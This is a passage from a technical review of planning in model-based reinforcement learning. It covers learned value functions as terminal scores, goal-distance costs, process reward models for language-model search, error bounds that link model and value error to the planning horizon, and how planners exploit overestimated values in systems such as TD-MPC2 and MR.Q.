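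VPFlow, the goal-reaching agent that learns its values from step counts, provides a test of these rules. Hu and Xu score each simulated step with a potential-based shaped reward that uses the learned value as Φ, then add up the steps with weights that can shrink faster than ordinary discounting by γ. In all their tasks with camera images, they use no extra shrinkage, so the sum is the ordinary return plus the terminal value, minus a constant. Every simulated step also earns a reward of −1, so the score ranks 16-step plans only by the value of their last state, although its formula looks like a dense reward.

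They compared it with the average value along the path, which gives earlier states slightly more weight, and with the highest value on the path. All three rules used the same trained networks.

| Task group | VPFlow's success rate | Lead over the better of the other two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 61.0% | 7.7 points |
| Moving cubes | 34.8% | 2.0 points |
| Scene with a drawer, a window and buttons | 33.0% | 6.0 points |
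| Button puzzles | 18.3% | 3.3 points |

The return-style score came first in all four groups. Hu and Xu point out that the highest-value rule can be sensitive to overestimation, since one inflated estimate among 16 is enough to make a plan win. The return-style score's leads are modest, especially for the cubes, and the comparison somewhat favours it because Hu and Xu tuned the planning settings separately for each dataset, including the extra shrinkage that only this score uses.

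*Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* applies a learned value at every waypoint but largely avoids double counting, because it trains a separate value network on episodes that end when the vehicle reaches the next waypoint, 4 metres ahead. Each value covers only that short stretch of ground and works like a reward for crossing it, so adding up ten of them estimates the cost of a 40-metre path. However, the network's final training uses returns recorded on complete drives, and if those returns run past the next waypoint, they reintroduce some double counting.

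This planner succeeded in 55 of 64 simulated drives to a goal, compared with 35 for a standard planner that scored paths by distance to the goal and the vehicle's pitch. A version that kept updating its values while driving succeeded 52 times according to the paper's table and 54 times according to its text. The paper doesn't compare the design with one that adds a long-range value only at the last waypoint, so the result supports learned terrain costs but doesn't show that summing values is better.

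The value network also receives the same assumed speed at every waypoint, and only the terrain input changes. This fits poorly with the paper's example of a slope that is safe at low speed but dangerous at high speed.

Beyond 40 metres, the planner relies on a much simpler guide, the straight-line distance from each waypoint to the goal.

### Distance to the goal as a hand-made value

Several recent planners use nothing but such a distance. They have no reward function and no value network. The user supplies a picture of the goal, an encoder turns it into a latent state z_g, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to it. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemWM*, write the cost as

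$$C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where ẑ_T is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan. LeWorldModel, a small model that learns directly from video frames, uses the same idea, and so does V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta.

Minimising this cost, C, is the same as planning with a terminal value of −C and no other reward. This value is not learned from experience, so it is more like Shannon's piece counts than TD-MPC2's value network. It is a good guide only when states close together in the encoder's space are also only a few steps apart in the world.

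A wall can break that link. For example, suppose a grid has a wall along column 2 with one doorway at row 4. The agent is at column 1, row 0, and the goal is directly behind the wall at column 3, row 0. The agent moves one square at a time, and for simplicity the latent state is just its position.

| Position | Squared distance to the goal | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start, against the wall | 4 | 10 |
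| Three squares towards the doorway | 13 | 7 |
| In the doorway | 17 | 5 |
| Past the wall, two squares from the goal | 4 | 2 |

The first three steps along the correct route increase the distance to the goal, so a planner with a three-step window stays against the wall. No plan of eight steps or fewer ends closer to the goal than the starting square, so the planner needs a nine-step window to choose the correct route. If it instead used a value equal to minus the number of steps still needed, it would head for the doorway with a one-step window.

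An encoder does not have to reproduce the room's layout, and one that arranged states by travel time would remove the problem. Training an encoder only to predict its own next output does not particularly favor this arrangement, but VPFlow's step-count values do push states into it.

Distance costs can still work well. Maes and colleagues compared planners trained on the same recordings of expert behaviour. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel, which plans with a distance cost, succeeded 94% of the time, against 12% for TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned reward and value. On a cube-moving task, the rates were 72% and 4%, but a policy that imitated the experts reached 84%. They suspect that TD-MPC2 failed because it chose actions unlike any in its fixed dataset, which made its predictions inaccurate. Sun and Zhu report that such tests usually last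 25 steps, short enough for a planner to simulate most of the way to its goal.

On longer tasks, Hu and Xu gave LeWorldModel a 25-step window, and it scored zero on 12 of their 13 datasets with camera images. PLDM, which also plans with a distance cost, scored zero on the same 12, but so did TD-MPC2, which has a learned value. The distance cost therefore can't fully explain the failures, and Hu and Xu also blame the way all three planners search for actions.

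A distance is safer to use as a shaping potential Φ than as the planner's whole objective. With shaping, the planner keeps the real reward, so a long enough window will correct the mistake at the wall. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals.

### Process rewards in language models

The same choice of objective now arises when a language model searches for the answer to a problem. The model writes a solution in steps, and the only natural reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The state is the text so far, and an action adds one more step. The planner's model of the world is exact, because adding a step to a text has only one result. The success of the search therefore depends almost entirely on how well the planner can score an unfinished solution.

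A process reward model is a network that scores partial solutions. *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on writing computer code, defines the score as the likelihood that the steps so far will lead to a correct final answer. Training labels often come from letting the language model finish the same partial solution several times and taking the fraction of completions that are correct. If 6 of 8 are correct, the label is 0.75. This is a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π, where π is the language model that wrote the completions. *AgentPRM* (2025), which deals with language models that carry out longer tasks, explicitly defines its process reward in terms of Q and V.

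The name covers a second quantity. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a reward, which reflects whether the current step is correct, from a value, which predicts whether the final answer will be correct. A true statement that doesn't help solve the problem has a high reward but a low value, while a small error that the model usually notices and corrects has a low reward but a high value. According to the paper, values are better suited to guiding a search.

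Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether a process reward model works as a value estimate. They used the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-Math and the process reward model released with it on 23 sets of math problems. If the scores were exact values, choosing the highest-scoring next step each time would be optimal, just as looking one step ahead is enough with V\*.

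The scores were much too rough for that. Their correlation with whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was lower still on kinds of problem that the reward model hadn't seen in training.

Cinquin and colleagues also compared ways of using the scores. Best-of-8 writes eight complete solutions and picks one according to its step scores.

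| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the last score | 72.7% |
| Best of 8, by the average score | 72.1% |
| Best of 8, by the highest score | 68.8% |
| Best of 8, by the sum of scores | 67.6% |
| Highest-scoring next step, 6 candidates | 71.6% |
| Highest-scoring next step, 20 candidates | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |

At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the language model often produced a correct answer that wasn't selected using the scores. Searching step by step took more computation than best-of-8 and gave no significant improvement. Increasing the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help either.

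The shaping identity would predict the poor result for the sum. Suppose one solution to a problem has scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and a longer one has 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The sums are 2.0 and 2.4, so the longer solution ranks higher, although the shorter one looks more likely to be right. Rewarding the improvement at each step instead, without discounting, gives a total equal to the last score minus the score of the problem before any steps. This ranks the solutions the same way as the last score alone. Averaging also removes the advantage of length, and it did almost as well.

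The study doesn't settle whether process rewards can serve as values in general. It tests only one small model and one reward model, which comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the paper that treats process rewards as judgements of the current step. A network trained on the share of successful completions might predict the final outcome better, but a search would still be optimizing imperfect scores. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) takes errors in the scores as given. Its search treats each score as uncertain and allows for plausible errors when choosing which partial solutions to extend.

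## How model error and value error set the planning horizon

A planner with a longer horizon relies more on its learned model and less on its value estimate. Researchers have proved upper bounds on how much return a planner can lose to errors in each, and these bounds show why a longer horizon can help. The bounds are too loose to use for choosing a horizon.

### What a wrong value can cost

Take a planner that has an exact model, simulates one step and adds V̂. Let ε_v be the largest error of V̂ in any state. The planner may overrate the state that a bad action leads to by ε_v, and underrate the state that the best action leads to by the same amount. It can therefore pick an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2γε_v. If it does this at every step, its return falls short of the best policy's by

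$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_v}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if a value function is within ε of optimal in every state, acting greedily on it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in return. This slightly tightened a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas. Small value errors can't cause arbitrarily large losses, but the factor multiplying ε is large when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 it is 198, so an error of 0.5 can reduce return by as much as 99.

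The corridor reaches the bound exactly, although the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* suggest that the bound is probably loose, and for most tasks it surely is. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once is worth 17.71 and staying for one step before leaving is worth 16.94, a gap of 0.77. Suppose V̂ is 0.43 too high in s0 and 0.43 too low in s1. A one-step planner then scores the two actions equally, and with any larger error it stays. At the next step it is still in s0 with the same estimates, so it stays forever and collects 10 instead of 17.71. The formula gives the same loss of 7.71 for the unrounded error of 0.4286.

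With a longer planning window, it takes a larger error in V̂ to change the agent's choice. The table shows the error at which the choice changes if V̂ is too low where the better plan ends and too high where the next-best plan ends.

| Window | Leaving at once ends in | Staying once, then walking, ends in | Error that flips the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | s0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | s3 | s2 | 0.53 |
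| 5 | s5 | s4 | 0.65 |
| 6 | the exit | s5 | 1.45 |

The gap between the two plans is 0.77 in every row. The scores weight value errors by γ^H, so with a longer window the errors must be larger to close the gap. At six steps the tolerable error more than doubles, because the plan that leaves at once ends the episode within the window and its score includes no value estimate.

These tolerances are small compared with a prize of 30 because the alternative closest in value to leaving now is leaving one step later. An agent with a five-step window and an error just above 0.65 plans to stay for one step and then walk. It stays, replans from the same room, makes the same plan and never leaves.

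The same reasoning gives a bound for any horizon H. If the model is exact and outcomes are deterministic, the value of the chosen H-step plan is within 2γ^H ε_v of the best plan's value, and the value of its first action is within the same distance of the best action's value. An agent that replans at every step then loses at most 2γ^H ε_v/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound falls only from 198ε_v at H = 1 to 181ε_v at H = 10.

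### Adding the model's errors

Sikchi and colleagues proved a bound for LOOP that also covers a learned model and an imperfect search:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\, C + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \varepsilon_v \right], \qquad C = \varepsilon_m R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + \varepsilon_m V_{\max}\, H\,\gamma^H.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε_v | Largest error of V̂ in any state |
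| ε_m | Largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state |
| ε_p | Amount by which the planner's choice scores below the best plan in the model |
| R_max | Largest possible reward (the smallest is 0) |
| V_max | Largest possible value estimate (the smallest is 0) |
| C | Most by which model error can distort one plan's score |

The error ε_m is a total variation distance, the largest gap between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If ε_m is 0.01, the model's probability that the next state falls in a given set is off by at most one percentage point.

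The proof adds up what one plan can lose and then repeats the loss.

1. The terminal value can be ε_v too high for the chosen plan and ε_v too low for the best one. This costs up to 2γ^H ε_v.
2. After t simulated steps, the model's probabilities can be off by tε_m. The planner can misjudge the reward at that step by up to tε_m R_max and the terminal value by up to Hε_m V_max. With discounting, these amounts add up to C, and they count twice, because the model can overrate one plan and underrate the other.
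3. The search may miss the best plan in the model, which costs up to ε_p.
4. The agent carries out all H actions and then plans again, so the same loss can recur every H steps. Discounted by γ^H each time, the losses add up to 1/(1−γ^H) times the loss of one plan.

The fourth step leaves out receding-horizon control. Sikchi and colleagues made this choice to simplify the proof, but it greatly affects the bound. With a perfect model, a perfect search and γ = 0.99, their bound falls from 198ε_v at H = 1 to 18.9ε_v at H = 10. For an agent that replans at every step, the bound at H = 10 is 181ε_v.

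The difference also affects how much the agent actually loses. For the corridor agent with a five-step window and an error of 0.65, the formula gives a loss of at most 1.88. An agent that carried out its whole plan would stay once, walk on and lose 0.77, which is within that limit. The agent that keeps replanning stays forever and loses 7.71, which is far above it. The example doesn't show that carrying out whole plans is better in general, though, since replanning is what corrects a model's wrong predictions.

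### The bound in numbers

Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values go up to 100, and suppose the search is perfect. Let the value error ε_v be 5 and the model error ε_m be 0.01.

| Window | Part from value error | Part from model error | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 198 | 1,188 |
| 3 | 327 | 198 | 525 |
| 10 | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| 50 | 15 | 198 | 213 |

Returns in this task range from 0 to 100, so no agent can lose more than 100. Every bound in the last column is therefore useless as a guarantee, even though most designers would be happy with a value error of 5% and a model error of one percentage point.

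The third column is odd. Model error is supposed to be the price of a long window, and C does grow, from 0.99 at one step to 9.47 at ten. But an agent that carries out ten actions per plan also makes a tenth as many plans. When V_max equals R_max/(1−γ), as it does here, the two effects cancel exactly, and the model's part of the bound is

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_m R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for every H. Taken literally, the formula recommends the longest window available, however bad the model.

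The trade-off between model error and value error returns when values can't reach R_max/(1−γ), for example because rewards are rare. If no state has a value above 20, the model-error term in the bound rises from 39.6 at H = 1 to 46.7 at H = 10. With ε_v = 0.1, the whole bound is lowest at H = 5, but even there it is more than twice the largest possible loss of 20.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that a longer planning horizon helps when value error outweighs model error, which they expect when data are scarce. LOOP's faster learning is consistent with this, as are results from other planners. POLO, which had an exact simulator, kept improving with longer horizons, while Hong and colleagues, who used a learned model, saw no gain beyond five steps.

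The bound is loose partly because of how it defines the errors. It treats a reward-only planner as one with V̂ = 0, so if state values range from 0 to 100, ε_v is 100. Setting V̂ to 50 everywhere lowers ε_v to 50 and halves the value part of the bound, although the planner makes exactly the same choices. The model error ε_m uses total variation distance, which ignores how far apart two predictions are if they don't overlap. If a robot's arm moves deterministically and the model places it a millimetre from its true position, ε_m is 1, the same as if the model had placed it in another room.

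An appendix to the LOOP paper replaces the worst-case model error in the bound with the average error on recorded data. The bound then needs extra terms for how much the planner's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced the data.

### Long plans are hard to find

The search error ε_p grows with the window in practice, even though it looks like a constant in the formula, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step.

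Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this cost with a chain of states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and every other action sends it to a dead end for good. Only the last state gives a reward. The planner has an exact model and exact values, draws m random sequences of H actions, and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are A actions, the chance that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

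$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^H}\right)^m.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 uniformly sampled sequences, the chance of sampling the best H-step sequence is 0.63 for H = 3, about 0.1 for H = 4, 0.01 for H = 5 and 10⁻⁷ for H = 10. A planner with a one-step window would almost certainly try all ten actions, and the exact value function would identify the right one. Chang and colleagues also note that acting directly on the value function would avoid this failure.

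The chain is an extreme case. Every failed sequence scores 0, so a method that refits its candidates to the best ones can't tell which failures were closer to success. In many robot tasks, a nearly right sequence scores nearly as well as the right one, so refitting can move the candidates toward it.

A policy network also helps. If it proposes the right action half the time instead of a tenth of the time, 1,000 sampled ten-step sequences include at least one fully correct sequence with probability 0.62. This works only if the policy is already fairly good. According to Chang and colleagues, planners often simulate only three steps partly because the search space is large and model error accumulates.

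### Which errors in the model matter

The bounds treat all model errors alike, but a planner uses its model only to score plans, so a wrong prediction that leaves every score unchanged does not affect which plan it chooses.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. A model with predicted reward r̃ is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and every function v in these sets, it gives the same Bellman update:

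$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(\tilde s')\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right],$$

where the policy chooses a, s̃′ is the model's next state and s′ is the real one.

For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 20. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 15, gives the right average. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1, yet a one-step planner with these values loses nothing by using it. If the task changes and the two real states are now worth 0 and 40 while the third is still worth 15, the model underestimates the average by 5.

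A value-equivalent model is equivalent to the environment only for the chosen policies and functions, and adding more of either rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues argue that a network should use its limited capacity for predictions that affect values, and they see this principle behind MuZero and several earlier systems. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticizes standard model learning for ignoring what the model is for, which may lead it to capture irrelevant details.

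VPFlow, the goal-reaching planner, follows this approach, because Hu and Xu train its model only on the known returns. They also trained a second version whose model had to match the future states as well, and compared the two on four datasets. The second version's errors in predicting the next state were between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but its success rate was no higher on any dataset. On a task with a drawer, a window and buttons, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0%, close to the 25% that VPFlow reaches there without planning.

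On another task, with camera images, success fell from 79.2% to 0 because the encoder collapsed, mapping every image to nearly the same list of numbers, which made the next list trivial to predict. Hu and Xu tried a standard remedy for collapse on the camera tasks, which helped but didn't close the gap. Collapse can't explain the drop from 78.4% to 28.0%, because in that task the system works on the raw state and has no encoder to train.

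The comparison changes two things at once. VPFlow's value network learns from the states the model predicts, including the wrong ones. In the second version, it learns only from real states, but the planner still applies it to predicted ones. Some of the drop may come from this mismatch, so the experiment is stronger evidence for training the model and the value network together than for the claim that accurate state prediction is useless.

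### Unfamiliar plans

MuZero is the best-known case for testing whether a model trained to predict rewards, values and the search's choices is value equivalent. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks with deterministic outcomes: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

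Over a few steps, the models predicted the results of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly. Errors grew as the action sequences got longer, even though none was longer than those used in training. Errors were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training made inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agent learned later. This is a problem for planning because a planner can't identify a better policy if its model predicts the wrong rewards for it.

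He and colleagues then tested how useful the models were for search. To isolate the model's effect, they replaced the value network at the leaves with random play inside the model, and they ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, search with the learned model worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. With guidance, it did better than the policy network alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by much less than search with the real dynamics did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

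Besides speeding up the search, the policy network kept it among actions that the agent often takes, which are the ones the model predicts well. This reconciles the MuZero results with VPFlow's success, because VPFlow searches only among actions that its policy network proposes. When Hu and Xu let a planner search over raw action sequences instead, average success across the 30 datasets fell to 10.0%, well below that of the policy network alone.

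He et al. limit their conclusions to MuZero as originally designed. Some later systems train the model with additional objectives, such as matching future states, and may generalise better when data are scarce.

### Shortening the discount instead

A designer with a poor model can also plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the task. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate a 2015 theorem by Jiang and colleagues on this choice. The agent is judged with γ_eval but plans with a smaller γ, using a model that it built by counting m observed outcomes for every state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, its loss is, with high probability, at most

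$$\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right] + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,u,$$

where u shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The bracket, here rearranged from the original, is the difference between the two horizons. It limits the bias from a small γ, and the other term limits the variance from an imperfect model. The variance term's factor 2γ/(1−γ)² is the same one that multiplied ε_m in the bound of Sikchi and colleagues, where lengthening or shortening the window had no effect on it. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts it from 19,800 to 180.

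If γ_eval is 0.99 and u is 0.01, planning with γ = 0.99 gives a bound of 198. The bound is lowest, at 87, near γ = 0.96, which is a horizon of about 25 steps. At γ = 0.9 it rises again to about 92. The formula selects a horizon, but a bound of 87 is a weak guarantee when the largest possible loss is 100. Even a task with 10 states and 2 actions needs about 68,000 observations of each action in each state to reach a u of 0.01 at 95% confidence, if all 1,024 possible policies are considered.

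Khetarpal and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on a small random task with 10 states and 2 actions, using 5, 10, 20 or 50 observations of each action in each state. With more data, the loss was lower and the best discount factor γ was higher. Giving the agent accurate prior knowledge of the task had the same effect. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore suggest raising γ gradually as an agent gains experience across a series of similar tasks.

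Shortening the planning window is a different remedy from lowering γ, because a planner with a terminal value still accounts for distant rewards. Lowering γ changes the goal, and in the corridor too low a γ would make staying the best policy.

### How much depth planners use in practice

If a good value function makes deep planning unnecessary, limiting the planning depth of a working system should reduce its performance only slightly. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) tested this with MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board.

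Hamrick et al. (2021) capped the depth of the search tree during training and kept the number of simulations the same. In most tasks, the cap made little difference to the resulting policy network. Trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better in both, as well as in Ms. Pac-Man and Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum. In Minipacman, a simplified maze game, deep trees made the results worse.

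MuZero's search helped most by providing training data and targets. Hamrick and colleagues scaled the scores so that full MuZero scored 100% and an untrained policy scored 0%. An agent that looked only one step ahead for its training targets, and never searched when acting, had a median score of 46.7%. Searching throughout training but not in the final test raised the median to 90.3%.

In a separate comparison, trained agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher when they searched at test time than when they acted without search. The gain was large only in Acrobot and Go. Searching longer than in training, with 625 simulations per move, lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the standard search, possibly because model errors accumulate in deeper trees.

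The small gains may reflect the tasks as much as planning itself. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require reasoning, even when they seem to. Their agents also trained for a long time on the situations in which they were later tested, which left little error in their values and policies for search to correct.

Even with the real simulator in place of the learned model, more simulations raised scores by a median of only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled, but its simulator also contained hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

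Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy network favours it. Scores fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and taking the one with the highest value did substantially worse than following the policy network. The simulator's predictions were exact, so the poor scores came from inaccurate value estimates for moves that the agent rarely made.

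## How planners exploit errors in a learned value function

Inaccurate value estimates can mislead planners that sample candidate plans, just as they misled Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search. These planners score hundreds of plans and keep the ones with the highest scores, but a plan can score highly either because it is good or because its value estimate is too high.

### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

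Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each worth exactly 50, and its estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so on average the planner predicts about 52.5 for its chosen plan and gets 50. The gap averages about 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.2 with 1,000, so a more thorough search inflates the prediction more.

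The choice does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. But if one plan is worth 51 and the other 99 are worth 50, the planner picks the better plan only about 8% of the time.

A value network's errors also tend to be larger in states that its training data don't cover. Suppose that 50 of the plans end in familiar states, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 50 end in unfamiliar states, where it is 2. All the plans are still worth 50. The highest estimate averages 50.4 among the plans that end in familiar states and 54.5 among the others, so the planner nearly always picks a plan that ends in an unfamiliar state. It would usually do so even if those plans were worth only 47.

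Refitting can make this worse. A neural network makes similar errors on similar plans, so inflated values tend to cover whole regions of plans. If many of the elites in TD-MPC2's first round come from such a region, the planner draws more candidates from it in the next round.

The same bias affects training. The policy network learns to propose actions with high estimates, and the training targets include the estimates for those actions. If the estimate for the next action is 2.5 too high and γ is 0.99, the target for the current state is about 2.48 too high. Chang and colleagues trace the study of this bias to a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz.

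### Why new data leave the errors in place

An agent that acts directly on its value estimates tends to correct them. It tries the overrated action, receives less than it expected, and lowers the estimate. TD-MPC2 and its relatives weaken this correction because they use two different ways of choosing actions:

1. The planner chooses the action that the agent carries out, and the agent records the result.
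2. Training updates Q̂ for the recorded action. The target contains Q̂ for the action that the policy network, not the planner, would take next.
3. The policy network learns to propose actions with a high Q̂, including actions that Q̂ overrates.
4. The planner scores the end of each simulated plan with Q̂ for an action from the policy network, and its choices become the next training data.

If the planner rarely takes the actions that the policy network proposes, the recorded data contain few rewards that could contradict the value estimates for those actions. Sikchi and colleagues call this mismatch "actor divergence" in the LOOP paper. Using the planner to compute the training targets would remove the mismatch, but each update on a batch of 256 recorded steps would then need at least 256 searches.

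*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the missing correction with a small world that has two end states; the numbers here are added for illustration. State A has a true value of 10, which V̂ estimates correctly. State B has a true value of 4, but V̂ estimates it at 12. From the left-hand start, the route to A also gives a reward of 3. A one-step planner scores A at 13 and B at 12, so it correctly goes to A but gets no evidence about B. A policy that followed V̂ alone would go to B immediately and find the error. From the right-hand start, neither route gives a reward on the way, so the planner prefers B and gets 4 instead of 10.

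That visit would also correct the estimate, so in this example the planner only delays the correction. Lin and colleagues argue that in practice errors build up faster than the agent can fix them, because each round of training widens the gap between the planner and the policy network. They support this with an upper bound on the gap in return between the two. With γ = 0.99 and a three-step window, the bound is about 66 times the previous round's gap, plus new errors. It therefore allows the gap to grow but doesn't show that it does, and they call it quite loose.

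Actor divergence doesn't always make the estimates too high. *DPMPC* splits the error of V̂ into two parts:

$$\hat V - V^{\text{planner}} = \left[\hat V - V^{\text{network}}\right] + \left[V^{\text{network}} - V^{\text{planner}}\right]$$

V^network is the true value of following the policy network, and V^planner is the true value of following the planner. V̂ − V^network is the error in estimating the network's return. V^network − V^planner is the error from estimating the return of the wrong policy, and it is usually negative because planners tend to earn more than their policy networks. Suppose the network would earn 30 from a state and the planner 50. An estimate of 60 is too high for both. An estimate of 40 is 10 too high for the network and 10 too low for the planner, so the measured error depends on which return researchers compare the estimate with.

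### Overestimation on complex robots

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average discounted return of its policy network over 100 episodes. The error was 15% on a one-legged hopper with four controls and 231% on a trotting robot dog. For a humanoid with two dexterous hands and 61 controls, it was 746% on a course of slopes and 2,159% on a running task. On the harder tasks, the estimates did not tend to approach the true values as training continued.

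The largest percentages can be misleading because a percentage error grows when the true return is close to zero. In separate tests in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), TD-MPC2's policy network scored only 8 on the running task, while its planner scored 136. The overestimate would probably be much smaller as a percentage of the planner's return.

An overestimate doesn't necessarily harm planning, because only errors that differ between end states can change the ranking of plans of equal length. Average errors are only indirect evidence of those differences, so experiments that change the planner or the value estimates are more informative.

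### The same planner in two similar systems

Chang and colleagues tested how planning affects the scores of TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, two systems with similar networks and training objectives. MR.Q also learns a model, but only because predicting the future helps its networks learn useful features. It chooses actions with its policy network, without searching. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then compared each system's score with and without the planner.

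They also measured how much each system's value-based score for a three-step window differed from the return the robot actually earned. MR.Q had the smaller error on 11 of 17 tasks. If prediction accuracy decided whether planning helps, MR.Q should have gained at least as much from the planner as TD-MPC2. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | MR.Q: prediction error | MR.Q: effect of adding the planner | TD-MPC2: prediction error | TD-MPC2: effect of having the planner |
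|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, running | 1.14 | −208 | 5.33 | +23 |
| Dog, standing | 15.5 | −238 | 3.68 | −349 |
| Humanoid, standing | 3.98 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Walker, running | 12.5 | −263 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Ant | 137 | +166 | 539 | −1,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 208 | −8,395 | 59.7 | +6,502 |

Scores on the first four tasks run from 0 to 1,000, while scores on Ant and HalfCheetah are much larger. Adding the planner made MR.Q worse on every task except Ant. TD-MPC2 did better with its planner on 12 of the 17 tasks, but worse with it on four of the five Gym tasks, which include Ant and HalfCheetah. The planner's effect therefore depended on the task as well as the algorithm.

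Overestimation matched the results better than prediction error did. Chang and colleagues compared the estimates with the return of the policy that controlled the robot, which was the planner in systems that had one. With the planner, MR.Q overestimated its return on nearly every task, but least on Ant, the only task where the planner helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were still far too high on the five tasks where it did better without its planner.

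This is a correlation across tasks, and an agent that performs poorly can have inflated estimates for other reasons. For example, an agent that falls more often than its training data suggest will earn less than it predicts. To test the explanation, Chang and colleagues reduced the overestimation directly.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

MRS.Q trains ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and at the end of every simulated plan. In the example of 100 equally good plans, if the ten networks make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging their estimates cuts the overestimate of the chosen plan's value from 2.5 to about 0.8. Taking the lowest estimate instead produces an underestimate of about 0.3.

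Using the lowest estimate also changes which plans the planner chooses. When ten estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest is on average 3.1 below the true value, but with a standard deviation of 0.2 it is only 0.3 below. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, the best familiar plan would now typically score about 49.9 and the best unfamiliar plan about 49.2. The correction is weaker in practice because networks trained on the same data share some of their errors, and when all ten estimates of a state are too high, the lowest is too high as well.

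The table gives average scores on more than 50 tasks. The Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older model-free algorithm, and the others are divided by 1,000.

| System | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planner | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
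| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few smaller settings, but the number of value networks clearly mattered. With two networks instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, while twenty networks did little better than ten. Using the average of the ten estimates instead of the lowest at the end of each plan, while still using the lowest in the training targets, reduced the scores by 0.33 and 0.19. These drops come closest to showing that the planner itself exploits high estimates, but the planner also collects the training data, so the change affects learning too.

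On the DeepMind Control tasks, MRS.Q scored slightly below MR.Q without a planner, and reducing the number of networks to two lowered the score by only 0.04. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does less harm on these tasks because the rewards are smooth and episodes never end early.

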